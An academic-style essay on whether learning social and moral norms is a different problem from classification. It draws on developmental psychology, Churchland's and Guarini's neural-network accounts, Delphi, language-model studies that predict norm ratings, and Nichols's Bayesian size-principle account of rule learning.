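# Is learning what people ought to do a different problem from learning to classify?

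## What the question asks

Norms are standards that mark actions as required, permitted or forbidden for some group in some context. They appear in every culture that anthropologists have described, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), and children learn much of what they need to know about them without deliberate teaching. Developmental psychologists and philosophers have long asked how children do this, and some computer scientists now build artificial agents that learn norms too. Much of the disagreement is over whether learning a norm is a special kind of learning, or whether the ability to sort things into categories is enough.

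A small child might have to work out which blocks are "daxes" after an adult holds up blocks of various shapes and colours and calls some of them by that name. The child might also have to work out where one may not sit in the same room. People keep off one chair because it is the grandfather's, and off the step by the door because it has to stay clear.

The two tasks look alike when written formally. In both, *x* is a case and *f(x)* is its label. With the blocks, *x* is a block and *f(x)* is 1 if it is a dax and 0 if it is not. With the seats, *x* is a place in the room and *f(x)* is 1 if one may not sit there and 0 if one may. If it matters who is sitting down, or on what occasion, *x* can be a combination of person, place and occasion, and *f* still returns 1 or 0.

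Psychologists have run experiments with much the same structure. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught three-year-olds a game called "daxing". A block that was half red and half blue served as a die, and players could put a block into a hole in a wall only when blue came up. A puppet then built something with the blocks, which was a mistake if he had announced that he would dax but not if he had announced that he would build. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, varied the location. The ordinary use of an object was fine in one place but wrong in another, where the object had a role in a game. Children could judge these cases by classifying each combination of announcement, place and act as "mistake" or "no mistake". But the children who had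 learned to dax also protested when the puppet got it wrong, which classification does not require.

### Classification and concept learning

Classification is the assignment of cases to categories by a rule learned from labelled examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce it with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. There is a set of possible cases (all papayas), a set of labels (1 for tasty, 0 for not), and a sample of papayas that the newcomer has already tasted. From the sample the learner produces a prediction rule *h*, which gives a label to every papaya, including those nobody has bitten into. Papayas turn up according to some probability distribution *D*, and a "correct" labelling function *f* fixes which ones are tasty. The learner knows neither. A loss measures how badly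 *h* does, and in the simplest version it is the probability of mislabelling a case drawn at random:

L(*h*) = P[*h(x)* ≠ *f(x)*], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Since *D* and *f* are hidden, the learner cannot compute this number. It can compute the training error, which is the share of the sample that *h* gets wrong, but a low training error may be worthless. Suppose *h* has memorised the labels of the papayas in the sample and calls every other papaya bad. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but if half of all papayas are tasty, it overfits and mislabels about half of the new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that fails in the same way because it stores old spam and catches only exact copies. Similarly, a child who has only memorised the two chairs from which adults shooed her cannot tell whether they will shoo her from a new one.

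The usual remedy is to restrict the learner to a hypothesis space, the set of rules it can consider. For papayas, this might be every rule that draws a rectangle on a plot of colour against softness and labels the papayas inside it tasty. A narrow space protects against overfitting but may exclude the right rule. Because the space is chosen before the learner sees the data, the choice has to be based on something else, ideally prior knowledge of the subject.

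Concept learning is a broader term, for working out from examples which cases a category covers, whether the learner is a person or a machine. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, begin with a child who hears the word "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs by. The word could cover dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things or running things, and Max fits all of these. Two- and three-year-olds nevertheless tend to get the meaning roughly right after a few examples, nearly all of them positive: adults point at dogs and say "dog", and seldom point at tables and say "not a dog". On Xu and Tenenbaum's account the learner keeps many hypotheses in play and scores each by its probability, so that

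P(*h* | examples) ∝ P(examples | *h*) × P(*h*),

where P(*h*) stands for how plausible the meaning was before any examples came in. The learner can then be fairly sure that the word covers other Dalmatians and less sure about wolves.

### Four features of norms

"Norm" sometimes means only what people usually do. It may be the norm in a village to go to the bakery on Saturday morning, but nobody does wrong by going on Friday. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, set this statistical sense aside and give four features of norms in the stricter sense.

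A norm sets a standard of correctness to which people can hold a particular act. It also gives people a reason to act, and it motivates them. Schmidt and Rakoczy contrast this with gravity, which nobody can disobey, whereas a norm makes sense only for someone who could do otherwise. Norms are also general, because they give the same reason to anyone in the same circumstances. The rule about queuing applies to any customer in any grocery shop, whereas a child's dislike of hard chairs gives nobody else a reason to stand. Norms hold relative to a context, so players may use their hands in handball but not in soccer. They are still general, because a norm covers everyone within its context.

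These features do not separate norms from categories very sharply. Generality and context fit into the function *f* once the description of a case includes the person and the occasion. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that standards of correctness apply to words too. Anyone who calls a dog a "cat" has made a mistake by the standards of English. So even in the blocks example, a child who learns "dax" learns a norm of language along with a category. Motivating force, however, has no obvious counterpart in the papaya model.

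### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish representing from motivating by direction of fit. Some mental states are meant to match the world, while others are meant to have the world match them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true or false depending on how the world is, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on whether the world comes to be as desired. Miracchi and Carter's *Refitting the Mirrors* retells Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration, in which a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both lists include butter and the man has margarine in his basket, he bought the wrong thing and the detective wrote the wrong thing.

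Schmidt and Rakoczy apply this to expectations. If a child expects Anna to take the sofa and she takes the grandfather's chair, the child's descriptive expectation was wrong and should be revised. If the child thinks that Anna *ought* to keep off the chair, that normative expectation doesn't need revising, because the mistake is Anna's. In this respect a normative expectation resembles an intention. But Schmidt and Rakoczy hold that it has both directions of fit, because it represents something that is the case and also motivates people to follow the norm and hold others to it.

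That is not a contradiction, because the contents are different. The family has a rule against sitting in that chair, and this is a fact the child can be wrong about. The child also wants nobody to sit there. Miracchi and Carter report that the philosopher Timothy Williamson treats desire in a similar way. On his view, to desire something is to fit the world to one's mind when it comes to the thing itself, and to fit one's mind to the world when it comes to whether the thing is good.

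If the contents are separated, though, it seems a classifier could learn the factual half, and the motivating half might be an ordinary desire the learner already had, such as wanting to get along with one's family. Much of the disagreement about norm learning is over whether this division is right or whether the two halves form a single state. Miracchi and Carter also argue that a great many attitudes and purposeful activities are subject to constraints in both directions of fit. If so, having both does not set normative expectations apart from the rest of mental life.

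### What people do and what they approve of

Someone who watches a group can learn its descriptive norm, what most members do, or its injunctive norm, what they approve of or think one should do. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, observed that people easily confuse the two because groups usually do what they approve of. To study the two separately, they chose littering, which American society strongly disapproved of.

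Researchers either littered the floor of a hospital's parking garage with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups or cleaned it completely, and they tucked a handbill under each car's windscreen wiper. There were no bins in the area. In the littered garage, 41% of returning drivers threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean garage. Society disapproved of littering equally in both cases, but the drivers saw different evidence of what other people did there.

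For some of the 139 drivers, a confederate had just walked past and dropped a handbill. In the littered garage, 54% of these drivers littered, compared with 32% when the confederate dropped nothing. In the clean garage, 6% littered, compared with 14%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the gap between the two garages widened significantly. Simple imitation would have raised littering in both. Cialdini and colleagues' explanation is that a falling handbill draws people's attention to the floor, and they then act in line with what they see there.

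The experiment measured conduct. Nobody asked the drivers what people should do with a handbill in a filthy garage, so the results don't show that they had lost track of the injunctive norm. A newcomer who had to infer the rule from the state of that floor would wrongly conclude that dropping handbills was fine. In the many places where conduct and approval coincide, the same method would give the right answer, and no one would notice that it was tracking conduct instead of approval.

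### Five ways in which learning problems can differ

Anyone who holds that learning norms is a different problem from learning categories has to say how the two differ. They could differ in the hypothesis space, the evidence available, the consequences of each kind of error, what the learned state does, or what makes an answer correct.

Candidate meanings for "dax" are sets of blocks, but candidate rules about a chair may have a structure that sets of blocks lack. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss people's tendency to read a new rule as act-based, meaning that it forbids bringing about an outcome but not letting it happen. "Do not put toys on that chair" and "see to it that there are no toys on that chair" agree in most situations, but only the second requires the child to remove a toy that somebody else left there. In earlier experiments,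 participants read a rule as act-based after just one example of a person breaking it on purpose. Ayars and Nichols propose that this tendency comes from an overhypothesis, a learned expectation about what form new rules take, rather than from an inborn bias. Most of the rules people meet are act-based, so they expect the next one to be. If Ayars and Nichols are right, the hypothesis space for norms differs from the one for blocks, but a general learner could have acquired it from experience.

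The choice of space can matter a great deal in practice. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) simulates an artificial agent that treats norms as explicit rules and infers them from the behaviour of experienced agents. The agent learned most of their norms within 300 time steps, whereas earlier "model-free" methods, which do not reason over explicit rules, had needed millions. It also learned too many norms, because some possible rules entailed others and its approximation method did not let one rule explain away the evidence for another that overlapped with it.

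A more obvious difference is in the evidence. The papaya buyer gets a label with every bite, and the child learning "dog" hears the word, but an empty chair has no label. People may avoid it because of a rule or because it wobbles, and a child who mostly sees people comply with a rule sees much the same thing as a child who sees people do as they please. The simulated agent had a similar problem, and often concluded that a norm did not exist when it was only hard to satisfy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, starts from equally ambiguous evidence. Norms do, however, come with sanctions. Unlike a count of empty chairs, a frown at someone who has just sat down is evidence of what the group disapproves of.

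The loss in the papaya model counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes about norms are worse than others. A child who wrongly thinks the chair is free gets a scolding, and one who wrongly thinks it is off limits stands for an hour. Let *p* be her probability that it is off limits, *a* how bad the scolding is, and *b* how bad it is to stand for nothing. Sitting has an expected loss of *pa* and standing has one of (1 − *p*)*b*, so she does better to stand whenever *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a scolding is nine times as bad as standing for an hour, she should keep off any chair that has more than a one in ten chance of being off limits, and an onlooker would think she believes in far more rules than she does. Ordinary classifiers can also make mistakes that are unequally bad. A spam filter that throws away a job offer does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through,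 and engineers deal with this by weighting the loss. Norms add a complication when the learner starts to enforce a rule that does not exist, because the error then harms other people.

The papaya rule makes predictions, and the buyer acts on them out of appetite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a norm that somebody has adopted guides that person's behaviour and serves as a standard for judging it. It often also moves the person to enforce it on others. Prediction, motivation and enforcement don't always occur together. An anthropologist, for example, may know exactly who will sit where in a household and feel no pull to comply. Theorists disagree about what motivates people to comply. If the motivation is instrumental, people comply for a reward or to avoid a reprimand, and should stop when these disappear. If it is intrinsic, they comply for the sake of the rule, though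 other motives can win, as when a diner feels that he should tip 20% but leaves nothing. An instrumental account can explain compliance with a classifier and some ordinary desires, whereas an intrinsic account must also explain why the label "off limits" motivates people when the label "dax" does not.

What makes an answer correct is the least familiar of the five in machine learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assume that *f* exists before anyone starts to learn, but a social norm exists because people accept it. Rakoczy and Schmidt, in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, call this its conventionality: a community creates the norm by sharing it, and the norm could have been different. If the family drops the rule about the chair, the right answer changes although the chair is the same. The learner is also one of the people whose acceptance counts. By keeping off the chair and scolding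 her brother, she helps keep in force the rule she is learning, whereas a buyer's prediction that a papaya is tasty does not make it tastier. Words are conventional too, so conventionality does not separate norms from all categories. Moral norms may be different again. Rakoczy and Schmidt note that on many accounts they are not arbitrary, because they rest on considerations such as well-being and fairness. If so, a whole community could be wrong about them, and a learner who reproduced its labels perfectly would still not know what people ought to do.

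If learning what people ought to do differs from learning to classify only in the hypothesis space, the evidence or the penalties for errors, it is still a classification problem, though perhaps a much harder one. Differences in what the learned state does, or in what makes an answer correct, are more serious for the view that norms are ordinary categories, because the model of classification doesn't include motivation and takes the correct labels as given.

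Rakoczy and Schmidt asked whether the mechanisms by which children infer causal regularities from a few observations also serve for learning rules, and left the question open. In a later review, Schmidt and Rakoczy arrange the possible positions on a scale from inborn, dedicated machinery to general learning, and doubt that anyone holds either extreme in its pure form. There are three main answers. The first is that norms are ordinary categories, which people learn the same way they learn what a dog is, by tracking features and frequencies. The second, which Nichols defends in *Rational rules*, is that norms are rules that people find by general-purpose statistical inference. This inference includes a principle that Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, adopt from research on word learning. The third is that norms need machinery of their own, such as the innate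 mechanisms that Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed for acquiring norms and for producing the motivation to follow and enforce them.

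## The case that norms are learned like any other category

In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that people learn to recognise cheating or stealing in much the same way as they learn to recognise faces. The view that norms are ordinary categories needs a learning mechanism, and his proposal supplies one.

Churchland's model is an artificial neural network that sorts photographs. It has layers of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength, or "weight". A photograph sets the activity of the first layer, and the weights then determine the activity of the layers behind it. Each pattern of activity across a middle layer corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Before training, the points for different photographs are in no useful order. A training program compares the network's answers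 with the correct ones and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Eventually faces occupy one region of the space and everything else another. The face region divides into male and female, and each person the network can name has a small area of their own. At the centre of each area is a prototype, and the network classifies a new photograph by the prototype closest to its point.

Churchland suggests that the brain has a similar space for conduct. It separates morally significant acts from the rest, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, then lying from stealing and betraying, with similar vices close together. He labelled his diagram of this space "conjectural", but several familiar facts about moral life fit it. Moral skill takes decades to acquire, far longer than it would take to accept a set of rules. A child who grows up among bad examples may learn well but acquire the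 wrong prototypes. People who argue about abortion seldom argue by deduction. One side calls the fetus a clutch of cells, the other calls it a miniature person, and each tries to get the other to see the case as closer to a prototype they both already have. In *Rules*, a later essay, Churchland objects more generally to theories that base moral knowledge on behaviour-guiding rules.

The papaya buyer's prediction rule contained nothing that moved him to act, but Churchland's account includes a second space, closely connected to the first, for the motor patterns that produce behaviour. He also describes a patient, EVR, an accountant whose IQ stayed at 140 after surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobe. Within six months EVR had lost his job through irresponsibility, and his marriage soon ended. The operation had damaged the links between an area involved in complex planning and the amygdala,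 which is involved in fear and anxiety. On Churchland's reading, EVR could still reason about his options but lacked the gut reactions that normally hold people back. This fits the category view, because it suggests that recognising what a situation calls for is one capacity and that ordinary emotion provides the motivation to act on it. But EVR is a single patient, and much of what went wrong in his life was imprudence, which is different from breaking norms.

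### Guarini's networks

Churchland drew his moral space by hand, but Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, trained neural networks to produce one. He was following up a suggestion by Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral questions have right answers but that people don't need general principles to find them. When critics asked Dancy how anyone could then learn right from wrong, he pointed to neural networks, which learn from cases without being given moral rules.

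Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die as permissible or impermissible. As Wallach (2007) describes the experiment in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, the network learned from 22 cases. Jack killing Jill and saving innocent lives was labelled permissible, while Jack killing Jill and making a lot of money was not. The network then classified 38 further cases relatively well, but it was sensitive to the exact make-up of its training set. Unless the cases in which Jack was the killer matched those in which Jill was, it could learn one standard for men and another for women.

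Guarini concluded that a network might manage nontrivial classification without principles, but that reclassification was "more problematic". People sometimes change their verdict on a case after noticing how it resembles or differs from another. His network could not do this on its own, nor could it give a reason for any verdict. Guarini argued that anyone who builds an agent that cannot question its early instruction assumes that its teachers made no mistakes. He also thought that people seem to consult explicit principles when they decide whether a difference between two similar cases matters. How much this weakens the category view depends on how much reclassifying a norm learner has to do. A child can learn to keep off her grandfather's chair without revising a verdict, but she will need to revise some if her family has taught her something unjust.

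In 2013, Guarini described a later network, the Moral Case Classifier. It reads a case one phrase at a time and keeps a trace of the earlier phrases in a kind of working memory. The phrases name Jack or Jill, an act (killing or allowing to die), and motives and consequences from a list of fourteen. Guarini supplied a verdict after every phrase instead of only at the end, because some networks could not learn the cases otherwise. He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Only four training cases involved killing someone to escape an imposed burden, and the network classified all 33 new cases of this type as impermissible. Four others involved letting someone die for the same purpose, and it classified all 33 new ones as permissible. Both results matched the verdicts Guarini had taught it.

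Guarini gave the network no information about which cases were alike, but it still grouped similar ones together. In the space formed by its 24 middle units, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence moved it towards the permissible end. The network classified one case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, even though a statistical measure of distance placed it closer to the permissible cases. Guarini thinks this kind of structure could explain how people can judge two cases differently and still be drawn to an analogy between them.

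Guarini interprets the network as containing "contributory standards". Killing always counts against an act and escaping a burden always counts in its favour, but how much each counts can vary. If that is right, a classifier that began with no moral principles has acquired something much like them, and learning categories differs less from learning rules than Dancy's suggestion implied. But Guarini had made the network's task easier than a child's. Apart from the two names, every phrase in the vocabulary was an act, a motive or a consequence, so the network never had to learn to ignore irrelevant details such as the colour of Jack's coat.

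### Judgments by the million

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a large question-answering system, on everyday situations described in ordinary English. They assembled the training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, from 1.7 million examples in existing datasets. Some examples concern social norms, some are short moral stories, and others concern racism and sexism. Crowdworkers had already judged the examples, and Jiang and colleagues kept those judgments unchanged.

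Delphi could generate a free-form judgment of an act, label a statement "agree" or "disagree", and pick the more acceptable of two acts. In the examples its makers displayed, the answers changed sensibly with the context. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child bad. It labeled exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong. A list of forbidden acts could not produce that pattern, because saving your child excuses killing a bear but not exploding a nuclear bomb.

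Outsiders found less flattering examples. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* reports that Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist there, asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save others. The answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100, and no again for saving 101.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models without training them for the task. The researchers paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, coincidentally also 555 Americans had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), producing about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for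 every scenario five times, and averaged its answers. They then compared each model's distance from the human averages with each participant's.

GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, accounted for 89% of the variance in the average ratings. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant came as close. Because the participants could answer only in whole numbers, Strimling and colleagues also rounded the models' estimates, which made little difference:

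| Model | Average error | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed, estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison with individual people is less impressive than it looks, because the models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own. Suppose half the participants rate kissing at the movies 7 and the other half rate it 2. The average is 4.5, so every participant is 2.5 points off, and a model that answers 4.5 is exactly right although nobody holds that opinion. A participant might know how the others would answer and still score badly. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest giving people the same prediction task in future. Even without this comparison, the models' accuracy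 is good, with an average error of less than one point on a ten-point scale.

### The argument and its premises

Taken together, these results support an argument of roughly this form:

1. A judgment about a norm is a label that someone attaches to a situation.
2. The labels follow patterns that a learner can pick up from examples.
3. Systems with no parts designed for norms predict the labels well.
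4. Learning norms therefore takes nothing beyond what learning categories takes.

The rule about the grandfather's chair can be expressed as labels on cases, and the ten-point scale shows that labels can also come in degrees. But this format leaves out the reasoning about a judgment and any action that follows it. Guarini's first network had no way to represent reasons or reconsider a judgment, and a rating of 4 for mumbling at the movies doesn't show whether the rater would shush the mumbler.

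The patterns are also real, though some are coarse. A learner could probably explain much of the variance across 555 scenarios just by knowing that fighting is worse than talking and that more is acceptable in one's own room than in a job interview. Cases are harder when a behaviour and a situation combine in an unexpected way. Participants rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, whereas the models treated reading as something a bored person does during the service. Mumbling is mildly rude almost everywhere, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, and the models rated it there at 1.9 or lower, while the human average was 4.

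When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. Strimling and colleagues take this as a possible sign of what cannot be learned from text alone, but the evidence for a fixed limit is weak. GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 4.7 points too low, and the three later models were all within 1.2 points on that scenario. Models that learned from much the same text could also share errors for that reason alone.

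The architecture of these systems has no parts designed for norms, but their training drew on human judgments. Delphi was trained on 1.7 million of them. Strimling and colleagues credit their result to statistical learning from language alone, but the companies behind the four models had also trained them on human instructions and ratings. Text is also full of people scolding, apologising, giving advice and complaining about their neighbours. If the people who wrote it used special mental machinery to learn their norms, the models learn from the output of that machinery without having any of it themselves.

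The results therefore support only a weaker conclusion, that a general learner with an enormous written record can recover the norms a population already has. This is strong evidence against the view that one can learn what is appropriate on a bus only by riding buses. Strimling and colleagues make a similar claim, that their results challenge strong versions of the idea that embodied experience is necessary. But a three-year-old cannot read, and she has far less evidence than the models had, such as a few frowns. The results don't settle how she learns, or whether a model could learn a norm that nobody had written about.

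### What annotators said and what is right

Talat and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that perfectly reproducing annotators' judgments would not amount to learning ethics. Even if the Norm Bank were a diverse and representative sample, they argue, it would be useful at most for descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right. But Delphi produces moral judgments, and in their view any model that does so inevitably creates and reinforces norms.

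Jiang and colleagues, however, had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, built from the bottom up to reflect judgments "appropriate to our current social and ethical climate", and said that they were not modelling moral truths. Talat and colleagues are unconvinced, partly because the last of the four stages that Jiang and colleagues list for a machine ethics system is "judge".

One of the two things the sides disagree about is where the correct labels come from. Here the category view has a decent reply, because annotators' labels are fallible evidence about any category. If most annotators label a whale as a fish, a classifier that learns to agree with them will be wrong about whales, but nobody concludes that animals need a special kind of learning. For purely social norms, the gap between what people say and what is correct may be smaller than it is for whales, since a community's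 acceptance is what makes such a norm exist. Moral norms are harder, because biologists have agreed ways of showing that a whale is not a fish, whereas people who disagree about a moral label often disagree about how to check it as well. Churchland thinks this difference is one of detail. In his view, societies improve their moral prototypes through long experience of living under them, with help from legislatures and courts, much as scientists improve theirs. He also says that a theory of how brains acquire moral knowledge would not be a theory of justice, so even on his account a complete explanation of the learning would leave the labels open to criticism.

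The other dispute is about how the answers affect readers, and here Talat and colleagues have the better case. "Most of the people we asked call this wrong" and "This is wrong" may come from the same data, but someone who reads the second is being told what to think. Delphi's answers took the second form, and calling the project descriptive does not change how readers take them. It would be simple enough, though, to reword the answers as reports of what people said.

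### Predicting a judgment and making one

Strimling and colleagues asked the models for a report, and they argue that human ratings are similar. In their view, someone who rates the appropriateness of whistling in an elevator is mostly giving her perception of a shared standard, not her personal taste. If they are right, predicting the consensus is a large part of making the judgment.

The idea that a person's judgment about a norm is an estimate of the average judgment is plausible for whistling, but much less so where people dissent. A passenger may know that most people disapprove of audible prayer on a bus and think that they are wrong. If her judgment were only an estimate of the average, she would be making a factual mistake that a survey could correct, but she has seen the survey and still disagrees. A model can predict the average correctly without holding either her view or the majority's.

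A defender of the category view can accept all of this. On Churchland's picture, the passenger classifies the prayer by her own prototypes, which differ from her neighbours', and their connections to emotion and action lead her to feel and act accordingly. Making a judgment is then still classification, but it uses the learner's own categories rather than a forecast of everyone else's. This position is coherent, but the accuracy figures give it little support, because Strimling and colleagues measured forecasts of other people's judgments. A defender must also explain why the passenger thinks her neighbours should change their minds about the prayer, when she would not mind if they sorted colours differently from her.

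### Inconsistency under rewording

When Austerweil changed one number in a question by one, Delphi reversed its answer without good reason. Other classifiers fail in the opposite way. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment (2024 Mar)* (2024) includes a project that edited the descriptions given to an ethics classifier. When edits of as few as three to five words changed the correct label, the classifier often failed to change its answer, and its accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%. Wording that hinted at a particular answer cut accuracy to 77%, while adding a misleading social norm cut it only to 98.8%.

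Both failures suggest that the systems had learned which wording usually accompanies a verdict rather than what the verdict depends on. This is a reason not to take high test scores at face value, but it is less clear whether it counts against the category view. Image and spam classifiers also rely on superficial features, and nobody concludes from this that spam is not a category. Presentation can affect human judgments too. Churchland expects moral perception to show priming effects, as perception in general does, so that something a person has just encountered affects how the next case looks. A better learner with more varied examples may make fewer such mistakes.

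The jump between 100 and 101 is harder to explain by a shortage of examples. Most people have never considered either number, but they can still tell that if killing one person to save 100 is right, then killing one to save 101 is right too. They seem to apply a general relation that covers every number. Training could happen to shape a space of prototypes so that its classifications fit this relation, but classifying by similarity to a prototype doesn't require them to fit. A learner that represented the relation as a rule would apply it correctly even to numbers that weren't in its training examples.

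## The case that general-purpose inference over rules is enough

Like Churchland, the philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people learn norms with abilities they also use for other things, but he thinks they learn rules rather than the prototypes Churchland proposes. A typical case does not reveal whom a rule applies to or exactly what it forbids. Suppose a family has a rule about toys on the grandfather's chair. It might apply to everyone or only to the children, and it might forbid only putting toys there or also leaving them there. A girl who dumps her bricks on the chair breaks the rule on every reading, so comparing new cases with hers would not show which reading is right.

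In *Rational Rules*, Nichols holds that someone who judges an act wrong is categorising it as the violation of a prohibition. The person is still classifying the act, but does so by applying a rule. Paladino notes in a review of the book that Nichols presents this as a fairly novel view, against those who think simple aversion is enough to explain moral judgment.

Some of the evidence for such rules comes from moral dilemmas. Most people think one may divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not push a stranger in front of it to save five. A common explanation is that pushing someone is more upsetting. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) made the dilemmas as unemotional as they could and still found a similar difference in people's judgments. They also found that people distinguish between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether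 it is wrong all things considered. A classifier would need two outputs to capture this distinction. The rule account explains why the two judgments differ: breaking a rule is one consideration in the overall verdict, along with emotions, costs and benefits.

Nichols's short answer to how people learn rules is that somebody tells them. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, reports that Nichols contrasts this with how a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of its cage. Parents can state a rule, so a child doesn't have to suffer for every kind of forbidden act to learn to avoid it. May thinks this understates the role of experience. Parents who say "don't lie" rarely list the exceptions, and children may learn that white lies are acceptable partly by noticing that nobody punishes them. On either view, adults leave a lot unsaid, and the child has to infer the rest.

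### The size principle

May explains the central statistical idea with a game. A friend owns dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times. Every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if they came from the ten-sided die. Each roll is 10/6 times as probable on the six-sided die as on the ten-sided one, so after twelve rolls the evidence favours the six-sided die by about 460 to 1.

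This is the size principle, which Nichols and colleagues took over from research on word learning. If a hypothesis *h* fits all *n* examples, and the examples are a random sample of the cases it covers, then

P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)^*n*,

where |*h*| is the number of cases that *h* covers. A hypothesis that does not fit one of the examples gets a probability of zero. The narrower of two fitting hypotheses spreads its probability over fewer cases, so it gains with each further example.

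For the chair, suppose there are four ways of producing the forbidden outcome: a child can place a toy there, throw one, tip out a box, or send her little brother over with an armful. There are also four ways of allowing it, such as leaving a toy where someone else dropped it. A narrow rule forbids only the first four, and a broad rule forbids all eight. If the learner starts out thinking the two rules equally likely, and every violation she hears about is a case of producing, her probabilities change as follows:

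| Violations | P(examples \| narrow) | P(examples \| broad) | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 8/9 |

She infers that it is fine to leave a toy where it is, though nobody has told her so, because none of the violations involved doing that. If she then hears an adult scold someone for leaving a toy there, the probability of the narrow rule drops to zero.

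Nichols and colleagues use this to explain why people read rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. A utilitarian rule would tell people to minimize a bad outcome, however it comes about. Many philosophers and psychologists have attributed the narrower reading to emotion or to an innate moral grammar, but on this account a sensible learner would reach it from scant evidence. According to May, Nichols explains intended harm the same way. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule against intended harm.

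The calculation depends on how the examples reach the learner, because a rule doesn't generate its own violations the way a die generates its rolls. If a parent only reacts to what the child does, and the child mostly produces outcomes rather than allowing them, she will be scolded mostly for producing them under either rule. The formula then no longer applies, and she can't use three scoldings to work out which rule is in force. She would need other evidence, such as a parent watching her step round her brother's toy and not minding. So the argument requires that parents choose their examples to illustrate the rule, or that learners assume they do.

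### Act-based rules and overhypotheses

In experiments by Nichols and colleagues, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every example had the form "X did something that caused outcome C", participants extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes of the same kind. They did not extend it to people who had merely failed to prevent such an outcome unless the examples included failures of that kind.

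The size principle predicts this pattern, but the pattern appeared sooner than the formula alone would suggest. One deliberate violation was enough, whereas with equal starting probabilities, one example raises the probability of the narrow rule in the table only to 2/3. The participants probably already preferred act-based rules. A learner who starts out 90% sure that a new rule is act-based will be about 95% sure after one example.

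Ayars and Nichols think this preference is a learned overhypothesis, not an inborn bias. The mathematics is much the same as for guessing the next marble from a bag. Suppose a learner starts by considering every possible share of act-based rules equally likely. If the first *k* rules are all act-based, the probability that the next one will be too is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which reaches 90% after eight rules.

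If the preference comes from experience, different experience should change it. Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies:

- In one, some participants first learned three act-based rules, while others learned three "consequence-based" rules, which also forbid allowing the outcome. All of them then had to work out a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule prohibited allowing the outcome.
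- Another compared participants who had learned one consequence-based rule with participants who had learned three. Three had a stronger effect. The marble formula points the same way, since it gives a probability of 2/3 that the next rule is consequence-based after one such rule and 4/5 after three.
- In the last, participants read examples of laws before they learned a new rule. Some of the laws were act-based, and others imposed strict liability, under which people are responsible even for accidents. Participants who had read about strict liability were more likely to think that the new rule covered accidents too.

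These results are evidence against a fixed bias, innate or not. They are weaker evidence against an innate bias that experience can override, because three contrary examples would override that bias too. Ayars and Nichols therefore conclude only that people might acquire the preference this way. Studying infants, or children in a community whose rules were mostly consequence-based, would be a better test.

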